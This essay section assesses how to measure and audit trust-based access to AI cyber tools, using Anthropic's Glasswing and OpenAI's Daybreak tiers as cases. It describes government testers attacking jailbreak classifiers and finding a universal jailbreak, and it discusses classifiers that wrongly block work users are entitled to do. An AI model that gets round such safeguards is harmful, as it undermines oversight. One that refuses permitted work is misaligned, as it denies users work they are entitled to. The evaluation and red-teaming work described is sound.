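No study has measured whether independent research as a whole gains or loses from trust-based access. The gains are easier to see than the losses, because researchers publish the work that approval made possible. Projects that researchers dropped after a refusal, or never started for fear of a ban, usually leave no record.

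## Measuring whether a scheme works

The main benefit of an access scheme is attacks that never happen, and nobody can count those directly. An evaluator has to estimate them and then weigh them against the honest work that the scheme delays or blocks. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. State the harm the scheme should reduce.
2. Choose what to compare the scheme with.
3. Measure mistakes at admission.
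4. Measure how often approved users still meet blocks on work their tier allows.
5. Track misuse by approved accounts, and attacks that move to other tools.
6. Publish the results, on dates set in advance.

The harm has to be specific enough to be counted. "Cyber risk" is too vague, but an evaluator could count break-ins that use flaws the restricted model can find. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, so a second measure could be the share of serious flaws that software makers fix, and users patch, before anyone can download a comparable model.

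The same scheme can look good when compared with closing the capability to everyone and bad when compared with opening it to everyone, or the reverse. Compared with closing it, the scheme lets approved users do more defensive work but also allows misuse by the attackers it lets in. Compared with opening it, the scheme prevents some attacks but also loses the work of the honest people it turns away.

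A provider could test part of the first comparison with an experiment. Anthropic has more applications for Red Team Access than it can review on time, so some applicants already have to wait. If it reviewed equally urgent applications in random order, it could compare how many serious flaws the early group and the waiting group fixed in the same weeks. This would measure how much access helps defenders, but not how refusing access affects attackers.

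### What to count and who has the data

| Measure | What it counts | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| False admission | Malicious applicants whom the provider approves | Nobody in full; the provider knows only the ones it later catches |
| False rejection | Legitimate applicants whom the provider refuses | The provider has the applications; applicants know what else they could have proved |
| Wrongly blocked approved work | Requests that the tier allows but the model or a classifier stops | The provider, or only the customer if the provider keeps no data |
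| Time to decision | Days from a complete application to an answer | The provider and the applicant |
| Time to revocation | Time from the first misuse until access stops | The provider; a customer or victim may know better when the misuse began |
| Harm moved to other tools | Attacks that refused or expelled people carry out with another model | Other AI companies, victims, incident responders and police, who each have a part |

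Two rates of false admission are easy to confuse. The share of malicious applicants who get in measures how good the check is, while the share of approved accounts that are malicious is the one to compare with the admission threshold. In the earlier vetting example, the first rate was 10% and the second only 0.55%, because most applicants were honest.

An evaluator should also count two kinds of false rejection separately. A reviewer may overlook a valid certificate, a mistake that better training might prevent. A rule that requires a year of company registration excludes honest new firms by design, so only changing the rule would help. Neither count includes people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

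Time to decision can understate how long customers wait for access. Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through a cloud company that Mythos access starts about five business days after approval. Switching access off can also take time. OpenAI says a change to a project's Daybreak settings can take about 15 minutes to take effect, which is long enough for an agent to take many actions.

Displacement is the hardest item to measure. Suppose a provider refuses 100 attackers, and 70 of them carry out the same attacks with an open-weight model. The scheme has prevented 30 attacks, but the provider can see only the 100 refusals. Incident responders could help by routinely noting which AI tools an attacker used, when the evidence survives.

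### Two programmes that each catch five people

A provider that reports little misuse may have vetted its customers well, or it may be bad at noticing what they do. Suppose two providers each have 10,000 approved accounts, and each confirms five cases of misuse in a year:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 10 | 250 |
| Share of them detected | 50% | 2% |
| Recorded cases | 5 | 5 |
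| Undetected malicious accounts | 5 | 245 |

A and B have the same public record, but B has 25 times as many malicious accounts. If detecting misuse also stops the harm, A would be comfortably within the threshold of the earlier admission rule, and B would be about twelve times over it.

To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know each provider's detection rate. Authorised testers could imitate misuse from 100 approved accounts at each provider, targeting only systems built for the test. If provider A caught 50 of the accounts and provider B caught two, dividing each provider's five recorded cases by its detection rate would give the right totals, 10 and 250.

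With two detections in 100 tests, B's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so it could have between about 70 and 2,000 malicious accounts. For A, the same calculation gives 8 to 13. The test would still show which provider had the problem, as long as real attackers behave roughly as the testers did.

The example also shows why recorded misuse is a poor target. If B raised its detection rate to 20%, it would record 50 cases instead of five. Its customers and the public would be safer, but its published figure would be ten times as high. A provider that expects to be judged on that figure has a reason not to search hard for misuse.

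### How many flaws Glasswing partners found

The best available evidence of benefit comes from Project Glasswing. For instance, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more by October by scanning open-source software. Reviewers had so far rated over 33,000 as high or critical.

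Outsiders can partly check the smaller number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, compared Anthropic's public dashboard with its critics' claims. By November 2, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings from open-source scanning and judged about 6,000 of them (94.2%) valid. That fits with the figure of 5,500 a month earlier. However, Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it.

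Outsiders can't do the same for the 129,000, because it comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and partners often repair their own software without announcing it. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because most partners aren't in the data. That multiplier is doubtful if the partners who answered had the most to report. The figure for flaws found is probably the right order of magnitude, but it depends on what each partner accepted as verified.

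### How many of them got fixed

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the open-source part of the project since April. Anthropic lists individual findings in a public ledger, and by November 2 it had marked only 217 of them as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

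| Figure | Count | Software covered | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified flaws, April to July | At least 129,000 | Partners' own and open-source | Anthropic's survey of partners |
| Verified flaws, April to October | 5,500 | Open-source | Anthropic's own scanning |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | Open-source | VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger |
| Maintainers have published a fix | 629 | Open-source | Anthropic's dashboard |
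| Marked fixed | 217 | Open-source | VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger |

Dividing 217 by 129,000 would be wrong because the ledger omits the partners' fixes to their own software. Even for open-source software, 217 is too low. KIberblick points out that Anthropic counts 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to 680 projects. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may help explain why it chose the harsher reading.

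Even 12% is low after seven months, and the trend is worse. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and marked 15 more as fixed. Some of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

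Anthropic now also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves some of the checking to volunteers. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed or published 34 reports by early November. Of these, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Curl is one unusually well-examined project, so other maintainers may get better reports. But an evaluation that counts only the flaws found leaves out the hours people spend ruling out false ones.

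An evaluator who wants to know how much danger a programme has removed should use maintainers' severity ratings rather than the model's. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### Why these counts don't measure the gate

The flaws that defenders found and fixed with a strong model can't show what restricting access achieved, because the defenders could have used the model just as well if everyone else had it too. With open access, more people might have found and fixed more flaws, but attackers might also have exploited some of them first.

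If a partner finds a flaw in June and fixes it in August, the restriction helped only if an attacker with the same model would have found and exploited the flaw during those two months. After August, the restriction makes no difference for anyone who has installed the fix. To measure the restriction's value, an evaluator needs to estimate how often attackers would have found and exploited flaws before partners fixed them, and can't get that estimate by counting fixes.

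Other models also improved while Glasswing was running. Anthropic reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, language models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Some partners would therefore have found many of the same flaws with publicly available models. Duplicate findings give a rough idea of how often. Anthropic has marked 1,654 findings in its ledger as duplicates, and VulnCheck takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, though some of those people may also have had Mythos.

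VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. That is possible, but a successful programme would also lead to few attacks, because defenders were supposed to fix the flaws before anyone used them. The low number fits both explanations, as it did with the two imaginary providers.

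In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company also plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. If maintainers then fix flaws faster, the deadline may be the reason, so comparing fix rates before and after January will reveal little about the effect of access tiers.

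### Delays, blocks and OpenAI's verification fault

There is less evidence on how the programmes run, and most of it comes from the companies' own admissions. Anthropic doesn't say how long its overdue Red Team reviews take, and OpenAI sets no target for review times. Both companies already hold the dates, so they could easily publish the median wait and the wait that 90% of applicants stay within.

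In July, Anthropic said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users. It offered a form for reporting both kinds of error. These reports would be useful data, though they would leave out people who gave up without filing one. Anthropic still warns that the current programme may refuse work that a user's tier allows.

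OpenAI's internal test of GPT‑5.6 is the closest thing to a published error rate. The model completed only 2.0% of advanced requests for Daybreak Blue accounts, but those requests included chaining exploits, which Blue isn't meant to cover, so most of the refusals were intentional. The 5% that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber failed to complete for Daybreak Red accounts is a better guide to wrongly blocked work, but OpenAI chose the requests, and real customers may ask for different things.

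OpenAI also had a fault in verifying applicants, which led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It doesn't appear to have said how many people lost access, how long the fault lasted, or whether it admitted anyone who should have failed verification.

The second round of checks could help answer the last of those questions. Suppose the fault affected 200 people, 150 reapply, and 140 of them pass. Anywhere from none to all of the 10 who fail and the 50 who don't reapply could be false admissions, because OpenAI now applies its current requirements and some honest users won't bother to reapply. So at most 60 of the original approvals were mistakes of the kind the new check can detect. OpenAI has the real numbers and could publish that upper limit without revealing how its checks work.

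Neither company appears to have published figures on misuse within the tiers, including how many approved accounts it has suspended and how long the misuse went on first. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million banned accounts covers all its customers, and its threat reports describe selected cases. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mainly cover tests from before release, when a model has few customers to misuse it.

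### What outside testers have examined

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart attacked several versions of the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks, both before and after release. Anthropic gave the two government institutes models with no, partial and full protection, and let them see the scores the classifiers assigned.

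This access helped them find serious weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works for many different requests. That discovery led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of fixing only that weakness. The account is Anthropic's own, but a company gains little by inventing failures. AISI switched the safeguards off in its more recent tests of the Astra models, so those tests measured what the models can do.

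None of this work tested whether vetting stops a dangerous person from getting an account. Classifier tests show only whether a dangerous request gets through from an account of a given type. Good results on them can't stand in for a test of vetting, because approval deliberately relaxes the classifier. The safety of higher tiers therefore depends more on vetting, which no outsider seems to have tested.

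OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people who find ways to manipulate account trust signals, comes closest to measuring whether a scheme works. It can reveal that a weakness exists but not how many malicious applicants get in, because nobody knows how many people tried and failed without reporting it.

### How to audit the vetting

An auditor could submit test applications with the provider's permission but without the reviewers' knowledge. Some would come from invented testing firms with little track record, others from people using a consenting colleague's certificates or a friendly reference. Findley, Nielson and Sharman used a similar method when they posed as customers of company formation firms. The provider would need to mark the test accounts without its reviewers seeing, so that approval unlocks nothing dangerous. Using forged passports would be illegal in most places, so the auditor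 should test document checks separately, in a laboratory with official approval.

An auditor can use a small number of test applications. In the earlier example, vetting had to stop about 82% of malicious applicants. If it stopped all 16 of 16 independent test applications, the auditor could be 95% confident that it stops at least that share of similar attempts. Cleverer attempts might still succeed, so the auditor would have to invent new ones each time.

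Honest test applications would measure how often the provider refuses legitimate applicants. Two firms in different countries with equally good evidence should get the same answer unless the published rules treat those countries differently. The auditor could also give a random sample of real refusals to independent reviewers who don't know the original decision. Where the reviewers disagree with the provider, somebody should ask the applicant for more evidence before calling the refusal a mistake.

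Security experts could review a random sample of blocked requests from approved accounts and judge whether the tier's rules permitted them. Anthropic should have most of what the experts need, because it keeps the programme's data by default. Customers with zero data retention would have to draw their own samples and report only the totals.

Testers could also use the imitation misuse from the detection example to measure time to revocation, recording when the suspicious work began, when the provider noticed and when the last sub-agent lost access. They could repeat the exercise using a working key from an unfamiliar network, as a thief might.

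CAISI and AISI are obvious candidates for this work because they already handle confidential systems. But the US government helps decide who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access, so a US agency shouldn't be the only auditor of that tier. AISI or a private auditor could check it, though the US government might not tell them why it refused someone.

The provider should agree before the audit starts which figures it will publish. In April, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing and which flaws had been fixed, and the provider could make a similar promise about its vetting errors. For each tier, it could publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals, the waiting times, and how many test applications and simulated attacks it missed. It could keep the methods secret and withhold details of any weaknesses until it had fixed them.
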